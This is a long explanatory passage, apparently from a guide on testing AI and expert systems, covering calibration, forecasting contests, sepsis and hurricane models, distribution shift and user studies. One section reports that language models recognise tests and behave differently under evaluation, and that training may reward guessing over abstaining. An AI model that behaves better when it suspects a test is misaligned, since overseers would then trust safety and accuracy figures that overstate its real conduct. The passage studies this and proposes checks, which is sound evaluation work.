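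which is lowest when p is 0.7. Other rules can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, the same source would expect 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%.

The score also exposes a serious weakness of ECE. Suppose 30% of patients have some disease. One forecaster gives every patient a 30% chance. Another gives a quarter of patients a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance, and both figures are accurate. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated and have an ECE of zero, but the first can't tell the clinic which patients are ill. The Brier score separates them because it has three parts:

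Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base rate × (1 − base rate)

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of claims in each probability bin that were true. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the overall share of true claims, so it measures how well a source separates true claims from false ones.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier score |
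|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The second forecaster's resolution is 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12. Anyone who knows the base rate can match the first forecaster's calibration, so calibration alone is not enough to count as an expert.

Calibration is also the easier part to repair. The clinic can tell nurses to read "95%" as 90%, which makes the model's most confident answers well calibrated. But relabelling can't separate the answers given at 60% from those given at 80%, since both groups are right 70% of the time.

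Brier scores from different tests are hard to compare because they depend partly on the base rate of the outcome being predicted, not only on the forecaster's skill. If 2% of patients are ill, someone who gives every patient a 2% chance of being ill scores about 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0, without being able to tell which patients are ill.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the best recent comparison of large models, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Some questions needed spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Lower scores are better, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103. Guessing at random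 and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a low Brier score as good calibration, but a model can also get one by being right more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of questions and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. The volunteer was right on only 70.5% and would have scored 0.208 in the same way. Varying their confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by only 0.04. This is one person on an unusual set of questions, and the strong models lost some ground by stating 25% on unknowable questions that they answered correctly much more often than that. Still, near-identical Brier scores concealed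 a large difference in how informative the confidence figures were. Newer models may do better, though Flash-Lite was itself one of Google's most recent models in the study.

### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each one. Testers can turn these probabilities into a confidence figure, usually by taking their geometric mean, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the many unimportant tokens in a long chain of thought distort this figure, so testers may count only the tokens in the final answer. Even then, a token probability applies to a particular wording, and a model may spread its probability over several wordings of the same correct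 answer. Many commercial developers also don't disclose these probabilities.

Testers can instead ask any model to state its confidence as a percentage, but when they ask matters. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before a model reasons, which is about whether it can solve the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which is about whether that particular answer is right. A nurse who already has the model's answer needs the second figure.

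A third method is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree, as Jain and colleagues did with their AI checker. A tester with an answer key can then find out how often an answer is correct when, say, nine out of ten attempts agree on it. Asking ten times takes ten times as much computing as asking once, and the method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

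Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence and agreement with a fourth method, a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it answers. They used five small models from the Qwen2.5 family on factual questions and mathematics problems. On the 842 test questions for which they had all three figures, the results were:

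| Source of the confidence figure | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement across ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Of the three methods, stated confidence had the lowest ECE and the worst Brier score. After adjustment on separate questions, most of its values were close to 28%, the overall share of right answers, much like those of a forecaster who always says 30%. An overseer who chose a method by ECE would have picked the least useful one.

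Stated confidence also depended heavily on the wording of the request. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. They had decided in advance that these should correlate at 0.6 or more if they measured the same thing. The correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. When asked for a number, the models gave 90 or higher about 87% of the time. These models are small and the figures may not hold for larger ones, but an overseer can easily repeat the check. An overseer who certifies a system's confidence should include the exact wording of the request in the description of the version.

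Stated confidence can be unreliable partly because of how models are trained. Developers first train a language model to predict text under a logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper and so rewards accurate probabilities. They then train it further to produce answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, the model scores higher on average by guessing than by declining to answer, and false certainty carries no penalty. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which training on human ratings distorted models' probabilities, and a 2025 benchmark on which training for reasoning sometimes made models worse at declining to answer. Training can also improve calibration, and *CALIBER* describes recent methods that do so for reasoning models through reinforcement learning on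 questions with checkable answers.

### Letting the system decline to answer

Letting a system with good resolution abstain when its confidence is low can make it safer. The tester ranks the answers by confidence and records how accuracy on the remaining answers changes as more of the least confident ones are dropped. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, dropping the 280 sentences on which the AI checker was least confident leaves 85% of the total, and the published figures imply that this raises accuracy from 87.7% to about 92%.

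The curve shows how many phone calls the clinic would need to reach a given accuracy. With the confidence figures in the first table, keeping only the 700 most confident answers raises accuracy from 84% to 90%. With the model described at the start of this section, which has the same overall accuracy, keeping 700 raises it to 96%. If the clinic requires 95%, the second model can handle 70% of the questions alone. The first may not be able to handle any, unless finer differences in confidence within its top bin help identify the correct answers.

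Both numbers are necessary, because a model can reach almost any accuracy by answering only the easiest questions. The clinic should choose the confidence threshold on one set of questions and confirm it on another, as with the exam. It also shouldn't assume that pharmacists will do as well as usual on the questions the model declines to answer, since Jain and colleagues' human raters also did worse on the sentences where the checker had low confidence.

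Testers can also use a scoring rule that makes a model choose between answering and passing. Ghosh and colleagues gave one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. A model that is right with probability p earns an average of p − 2(1 − p) points by answering, so it should answer only if p is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher. Their stated confidence, their decisions to pass, or both must have been a poor guide to how likely they were to be right. Raising the penalty to 19 points would raise the break-even probability to 95%, the nurse's threshold.

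### Subgroups and hard cases

A model's stated confidence can be accurate overall but too high for one group of patients. Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 900 of them are right. If 100 of those answers concern patients with kidney disease and only 70 of these are right, then the model is right on about 92% of the others, and a nurse with a kidney patient should read "90%" as 70%.

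Human forecasts show a similar pattern. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

Testers can check this by repeating the calibration check within each group that matters, but they need enough cases in each one. If the model were right 90% of the time, its score on 100 kidney questions would rarely fall outside 84% to 96%, so a score of 70% is clear evidence of a problem. The same score on only ten questions would be weak evidence. A tester who checks 20 well-calibrated groups at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm, so it is best to name a few important groups in advance and confirm any surprising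 results with new questions.

To check confidence on hard questions, the tester has to define "hard" without using the model's own results, because even a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident on the questions it got wrong. The clinic could define hard questions as those that many pharmacists got wrong. If the model is overconfident on those, the clinic can adjust the confidence figures that nurses see for these questions or exclude the questions from the intended use.

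### Forecasting contests

The strongest evidence about a source's confidence is a record of predictions it made before anyone knew the outcomes, because the answers can't have leaked and a developer can't have tuned the system to them. The clinic could build such a record by logging the model's answer and confidence before a pharmacist settles each question. Where outcomes take years, an overseer may have to rely on seed questions, whose answers the overseer already knows.

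*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that anyone can get a high hit rate by predicting easy things, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. It is more useful to compare a system with other forecasters on the same questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs such contests between AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters with strong records on the site. Its head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), where each probability is the one that side gave to what actually happened.

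*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. On yes-or-no questions, a gap of 20 points would mean that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a gap of 0.26 would mean about 0.25% less.

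The summer difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but the published figures imply a 95% interval from about 6.5 points in the professionals' favour to 6 points in the bots' favour. The bots would therefore pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 points but not one with a margin of 5.

The result also applies only to the ten best bots combined as a team, which nearly matched the professionals. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. An overseer who buys a single forecasting system therefore can't assume that it matches the professionals.

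Results from other contests are at least as favourable to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that AI probably now forecasts as well on that benchmark as superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. De Neufville works with a company that makes one such agent.

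Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI entrants on ForecastBench anchor on prices in prediction markets, where people bet on events. The firm sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. A system that copies a good market price will be well calibrated and have high resolution, but it won't help on a question with no market. Scoring the market price as another entrant would show how much the system adds. Good Judgment also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but the 2026 results have made that evidence out of date. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but says it is unknown how far this extends to less usual ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

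### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting has a longer record and a very strong specialist baseline, the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts, with errors as much as 30% smaller five days ahead. It also did better at most lead times in 2025. The model and the official forecasts were about equally accurate on storm strength. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims the model can give an extra day of warning, but Franklin's comparison is more persuasive because it comes from outside the company.

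According to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the center began using the model in its official forecasts in 2025, so the two sets of forecasts are not independent. Although the specialists could see the model's output, the paths they predicted were less accurate on average. Some of the difference was deliberate. Lowry explains that the center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials planning an evacuation can't act on a path that moves back and forth every six hours. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors of any forecast, but its predictions jumped around at first.

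Successive forecasts of one storm tend to share the same mistakes, so the number of storms limits the evidence more than the number of forecasts does. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only ten named storms in the Atlantic, one of them a hurricane, although the Pacific had a record number. The hurricane, Isaias, made DeepMind's model famous. The model correctly predicted from the start that the storm would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first predicted southeastern Louisiana. This was impressive, but it is one case, so the season-to-date averages are better evidence.

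Those averages measure distance from the true path, so they show accuracy and not calibration. To test the model's confidence, a tester would need an ensemble, a set of forecasts that the system runs side by side. If 16 of 64 forecasts take a storm across an island, the system's forecast is in effect a 25% chance of a crossing. The tester could collect many such cases and check whether the storm crossed the island in about a quarter of them.

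A good record also applies only to one system and one task, and Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) cautions against treating AI hurricane models as interchangeable. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm paths about as well as DeepMind's, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than historical averages. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut those errors by a factor of three when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms. Because they already knew how strong those storms had been, the better test is how the corrected model does on storms that formed after it was introduced.

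## Testing whether results carry over to new cases and real use

The clinic's language model was right on 840 of 1,000 questions, but all the questions came from the same nurses over the same few months. Next year the nurses will ask about new drugs, and a second clinic may have older patients with more kidney disease. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build or test a system and the cases it handles in use. The usual margin of error doesn't cover this shift, because it is calculated on the assumption that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

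### How the cases can change

| What changes | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The clinic uses the eye system on patients with a history of retinopathy, whom its trial excluded | Hold out whole sites and report results by subgroup |
| Equipment | The clinic buys a camera that renders colours differently | Photograph the same patients with both cameras |
| Prevalence | The clinic starts screening newly diagnosed patients, fewer of whom have eye disease | Recalculate what a referral means at the new rate |
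| Date | A guideline changes a dose after the developer has finished training | Use questions from a later period |
| Rare cases | A patient on one class of diabetes drug has ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, with nearly normal blood sugar | Write such cases deliberately |
| Questions that only look as if they belong | A nurse asks about metformin for a patient who has polycystic ovary syndrome and no diabetes | Add questions that the system should decline |

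A change in prevalence can mislead users even if the system works as before. In the eye system's trial, 23.8% of patients had the disease, and about 75% of the people it flagged were ill. At a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, only 51% of those flagged would be ill if the system's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

A random sample usually misses rare cases. If one question in 2,000 is about ketoacidosis with normal blood sugar, a random test of 1,000 questions has a 61% chance of including none. The metformin question is also hard to catch, but because it reads like hundreds of ordinary diabetes questions. The model may answer with a diabetes dose and high confidence, and a calibration check on diabetes questions would not reveal this.

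### The Epic sepsis model

External validation means testing a system on cases from a site its developer didn't use, preferably with testers who don't work for the developer. A well-known example involves a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at the time whether a patient has sepsis. Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

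Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. Its AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

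University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by raising its score just as doctors begin to act, when nobody needs the alert any more. The Michigan team excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

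So the study is mainly evidence that Epic's reference standard did not match what hospitals needed to know. Epic could have tested the model at a dozen held-out hospitals and still missed this problem if it had used the same definition at all of them. Differences between hospitals were also a problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in outside studies of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that results for several of Epic's prediction tools were lower in outside studies than in the company's own, and highly variable.

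Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained locally, on a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the cases they analysed:

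| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old version ran in the background on the same patients and had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. That is a fairer comparison than the 0.63 from 2021, when the investigators defined sepsis differently. This time the outside results were also close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But at least about three quarters of the flagged patients still did not have sepsis, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. The thresholds also don't transfer between sites. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught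 fewer than 60% of its cases.

These figures may still overstate the model's performance. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the investigators excluded patients who developed sepsis before it could give one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The investigators' definition of sepsis also required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt a doctor to do. Sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that the new alerts added little bias of this kind.

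According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version as of August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Holding out sites and periods

Developers often split patients at random into a training group and a test group, which shows how the system does on more patients from the same hospitals. If one hospital photographs its sickest patients with an old camera, the software may learn to recognise the camera and score well on a random split because of it. A tester who holds out whole hospitals is much more likely to notice this problem. Holding out the most recent months shows whether the system depends on hospital practices that have since changed.

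The number of sites can limit the evidence more than the number of patients does. Wong and colleagues had enough patients to narrow the 95% interval for Michigan's AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.83. But if we treat the four sites' AUROCs as a random sample from a bell curve, the 95% range for a fifth site runs from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. This calculation is crude, but it supports Wong and colleagues' advice that each hospital should validate the model on its own patients. *Transforming sepsis management* lists reasons for hospitals to differ, including their patients, medical practice and data quality.

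The four AUROCs average 0.87, which would mislead a hospital like Michigan, so a tester should report the worst site or subgroup beside the average. But the worst result will be partly bad luck. If a model's true accuracy is 85% in each of ten groups and each group gets 100 questions, the lowest score will typically be around 80%. As with calibration in subgroups, the tester should confirm a bad result with new questions. Wong and colleagues also checked the sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major departure from that pattern.

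### Altering the questions

Arranging a test at a second hospital is difficult. It is much easier to alter exam questions in ways that should not affect whether a competent candidate gets them right. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They took 100 questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions, the researchers gave six models both versions of those 68.

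All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. The other three fell by between 26 and 37 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues take this as a sign that models match familiar patterns, since both versions require the same clinical reasoning.

That last step is debatable because the altered question requires a harder judgment. A candidate can answer the original by picking the best option on the list, but the altered version also requires deciding that the best remaining option isn't good enough. No people took the test, so nobody knows how far doctors' scores would have fallen. Still, patients don't come with a list of options, and a fall from 81% to 43% is too large to ignore.

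*The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on six medical benchmarks that combine text and images. The models often chose the right answer even without the image. If a model can answer a question without seeing the X-ray, the question doesn't test whether it can read X-rays. Models also changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt, and some newer models were at least as brittle as older ones despite higher scores.

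Some alterations to an exam lower scores less than others. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* shuffled the answer options and ran the exam five times, and all five models averaged above 80%. OpenAI's o1-preview did better than the majority vote of a group of medical physicists. Shuffling is a mild test because the correct answer is still among the options.

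False statements in the question can reduce accuracy more, and they are realistic because nurses and patients sometimes believe things that aren't true. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) describes four models that correctly classified a tweet as favourable to vaccines, but all got it wrong after the investigators inserted a false claim about how well vaccines work. In another case, three models changed a correct "yes" to "maybe".

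When test questions are reworded, an overseer should count how many answers change as well as compare the two scores. If 5% of answers go from right to wrong and another 5% go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but at least one answer in ten depends on the wording. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly argues that the final score isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether a model relied on the right evidence.

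Some changes to a test question should change the answer. If a question about metformin describes a patient with normal kidney function, a second version can describe a patient whose kidneys are failing, for whom the drug is no longer safe. A model that recommends metformin both times looks stable but has ignored the most important fact in the second version.

### Questions the system should decline

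The clinic's test also needs questions that have no good answer. One might ask for the maximum dose of a drug that doesn't exist. Another might ask for a dose that depends on kidney function but leave out the patient's kidney function. *MedVH*, a test of models that read medical images, includes questions about features that are not in the image. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) altered exam questions so that no option was right and found that accuracy dropped substantially when models had to abstain.

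A model that declined every question would score perfectly on unanswerable ones, so the tester should mix in answerable questions and report both how often the model declines the unanswerable ones and how often it answers the others, much like sensitivity and specificity. The test also needs a fair number of unanswerable questions because, by the 3/n rule, a model that correctly declines all of 100 could still answer up to 3% of such questions.

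### Repeating the questions

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so two models with the same score may not be equally reliable. Suppose two models both score 85%, but one always answers the same 85% of questions correctly and fails the rest, while the other has an 85% chance of being right each time it answers any question. If a clinic asks each question five times, the first model will be right all five times on 85% of questions, and the second on about 44%.

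The single score of 85% doesn't distinguish the two models, but the second model's errors are easier to fix, because taking the majority of five answers would raise its accuracy to about 97%. Repetition can't help the first model, which fails the same questions every time, but a tester can find out which questions those are and exclude them from the intended use.

The best recent data on this come from outside medicine, in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 questions that most people can answer without any expertise. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, with each family built from a seed question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least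 once in four attempts.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, the top five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. One weaker model scored 18.6%. The top five succeeded at least once in every family of variants, so they had the necessary abilities but did not apply them reliably.

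Part of the fall is expected from probability alone, since a model with a 97% chance of being right on each try will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time if its errors are independent. The single-try score matters for a nurse who asks one question, and consistency matters for an agent that has to complete a chain of steps without a mistake. Neither figure is an estimate of how often these models fail in general, because the seed questions were ones that some model had already answered incorrectly.

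Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A clinic considering a general-purpose model to read its retinal photographs should test it separately on that task, even if it answers written questions well.

### The Oxford experiment

In all these tests, somebody gives the system a complete question and reads its answer carefully. Patients have to work out for themselves what to tell the system and how to interpret its answer.

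For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten written medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed unanimously on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

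The investigators randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a health website. They collected 600 responses in each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time.

People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were significantly higher, at 1.76 times those of people using the models. If a third of the people using the models named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

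The conversations show where the correct answers got lost:

| Stage | How often a relevant condition appeared |
|---|---|
| The model's answer when given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Anywhere in the conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first drop occurred partly because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the investigators read closely, the opening message gave only some of the necessary details, and in 9 of those the participant never added any more symptoms. The models also contributed. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

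The second and larger drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

Tests without real users did not predict these results. The team selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions for a scenario in which its users scored below 20%. The team also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or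 all ten chose a wrong one.

The participants were not ill and received £2.25 each, so they may have taken less care than a worried patient would. But the control group had the same incentives. The models' age is a more serious limitation, since the experiment ran from August to October 2024. A current model might recover some of the missing information with better questions. The investigators say it is unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks would help real users or just widen the gap.

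The clinic's nurses know more medicine than the public and would probably leave out less, but that may not be enough to solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who used a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### Certifying the system with its users

An overseer should therefore certify the system together with the people who use it. A claim for the clinic might be that diabetes nurses with an hour's training on a named version of the model choose the right action more often than nurses who use their usual sources. To test this, the clinic would randomly assign nurses to the model or their usual sources, describe each case as a patient would, and score the nurse's decision. If nurses choose the right action 75% of the time with their usual sources and would do so 85% of the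 time with the model, the clinic needs about 250 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It needs more if each nurse makes several of the decisions.

Testing the model alone is still useful as a first step. A model that gives wrong doses when it has all the facts will probably not do better with a nurse's summary, so the clinic can reject it without running a user test. But if a model passes that first test and nurses still do badly with it, a different interface or more training may help, and the clinic should repeat the user test after either change.

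The eye system depends less on its users, because it gives only a referral decision and nobody has to interpret a conversation. Someone still has to take a good photograph, so the claim for the system specifies trained staff.

### Systems that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if a system behaves differently when tested than in real use. This is hardly a concern for software that only classifies photographs, as long as the test photographs resemble those in use. But a language model can pick up many clues that it is being tested, such as tidy wording, multiple-choice options or a scenario that seems contrived. The forum writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic, in its own investigations, found Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of its recent models.

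Recognising a test does no harm if it doesn't affect the model's behaviour, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic looked for evidence of it by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, its reviewers judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A model that is more careful when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, and training that rewards pleasing a grader could produce such a model.

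These findings are about conduct, and it is less clear whether recognising an exam affects how often a model gets a drug dose right. An overseer can find out by scoring the model's ordinary work. For example, a clinic could log the model's answers, draw a random sample each month, and have a pharmacist grade it. Because the clinic chooses the sample after the model has answered, the model can't tell from a question whether its answer will be graded.

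If the model scored 85% on the 200-question exam and 76% on 300 ordinary questions, the difference would be 9 points, with a margin of error of about 7. That would be good evidence that the exam overstates the model's everyday accuracy, but it wouldn't show why. The nurses' questions may be harder, or the exam format may raise the score. To find out, the clinic can give the model the same 300 questions again in exam format. If it does much better, the format is making the difference, whether through test recognition or through something simpler, such as clearer instructions.

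The sample has to include cases that nobody would otherwise look at again. Specialists examine the patients whom the eye system refers, so they discover its false alarms, but patients whose disease it misses are sent home without that examination. To count these misses, the clinic would have to give a random sample of the cleared patients a full eye examination. If 300 of them came and 12 had the disease, the clinic could estimate that between about 2% and 7% of all cleared patients have it.

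## Judging expertise where there is no answer key

Every test described so far requires someone to find out eventually which answers were right. For the eye system, a full eye examination shows whether a patient it cleared was really free of disease. No comparable check exists for some other questions that staff might ask a language model. A nurse may ask whether to relax the blood-sugar target of a frail 84-year-old who hates injections, or the manager may ask whether the clinic should still run its own eye screening in fifteen years.

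### How people can check an answer

| When someone can check it | Example | What a person who relies on it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| At once | A mathematical proof written for a proof-checking program | The program, and the translation of the theorem into its language |
| Later | A forecast of next year's sepsis rate | The source's record on earlier forecasts |
| Only through other experts | A legal opinion or a research plan | The experts who review it |
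| Hardly at all | A philosophical position or a fifty-year policy | The source itself, or the reader's own view of its arguments |

Readers can accept a proof written in a language such as Lean without trusting its author, because a program checks every step. Someone still has to read the theorem's statement to confirm it is the intended one, since the program would also accept a correct proof of a different theorem. A research plan is harder to check, because carrying it out shows how that plan went but not how the rejected plans would have gone.

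Many pieces of work belong in several rows. In a legal memo, a clerk can immediately check whether the cited cases exist, a court may later rule on the main argument, and only another lawyer can judge the advice to settle. It makes sense to split up such work and check the parts that can be checked. Finding invented cases is a good reason to distrust the advice, though confirming that all the cases exist is only weak evidence that the advice is sound.

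Deference is therefore hardest to justify where people would most like to defer. They have little need to defer when they can easily check the answers. When nobody can check them, a reliable adviser would be extremely valuable, but no track record exists to show that the adviser is reliable. *Expert Elicitation* describes the same difficulty with human experts: people consult them when other data don't exist, and the lack of data also makes their accuracy hard to measure. An overseer has to rely on indirect evidence, starting with whether the adviser ever had a chance to learn the skill.

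### A regular environment and prompt feedback

Gary Klein studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman studied experts' mistakes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they report that they expected to disagree about when to trust professional intuition but mostly agreed. They settled on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues linked to particular outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

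Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition, and in a fifteen-year study highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century physician had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

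When developers first train a language model to predict text, it gets immediate and unambiguous feedback, but that feedback shows only how well it predicted what people wrote. What people wrote about drug doses is mostly right. Where people repeat a mistake, training rewards the model for repeating it, so the model is in much the same position as the typhoid doctor. Later training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, gives the model feedback on correctness and far more practice than any person could get.

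The question about the frail patient meets the two conditions less well. The effects of a relaxed target take months to appear and differ between patients, and few people record them alongside the decision that caused them. For the fifteen-year plan, neither condition holds for a person or a machine.

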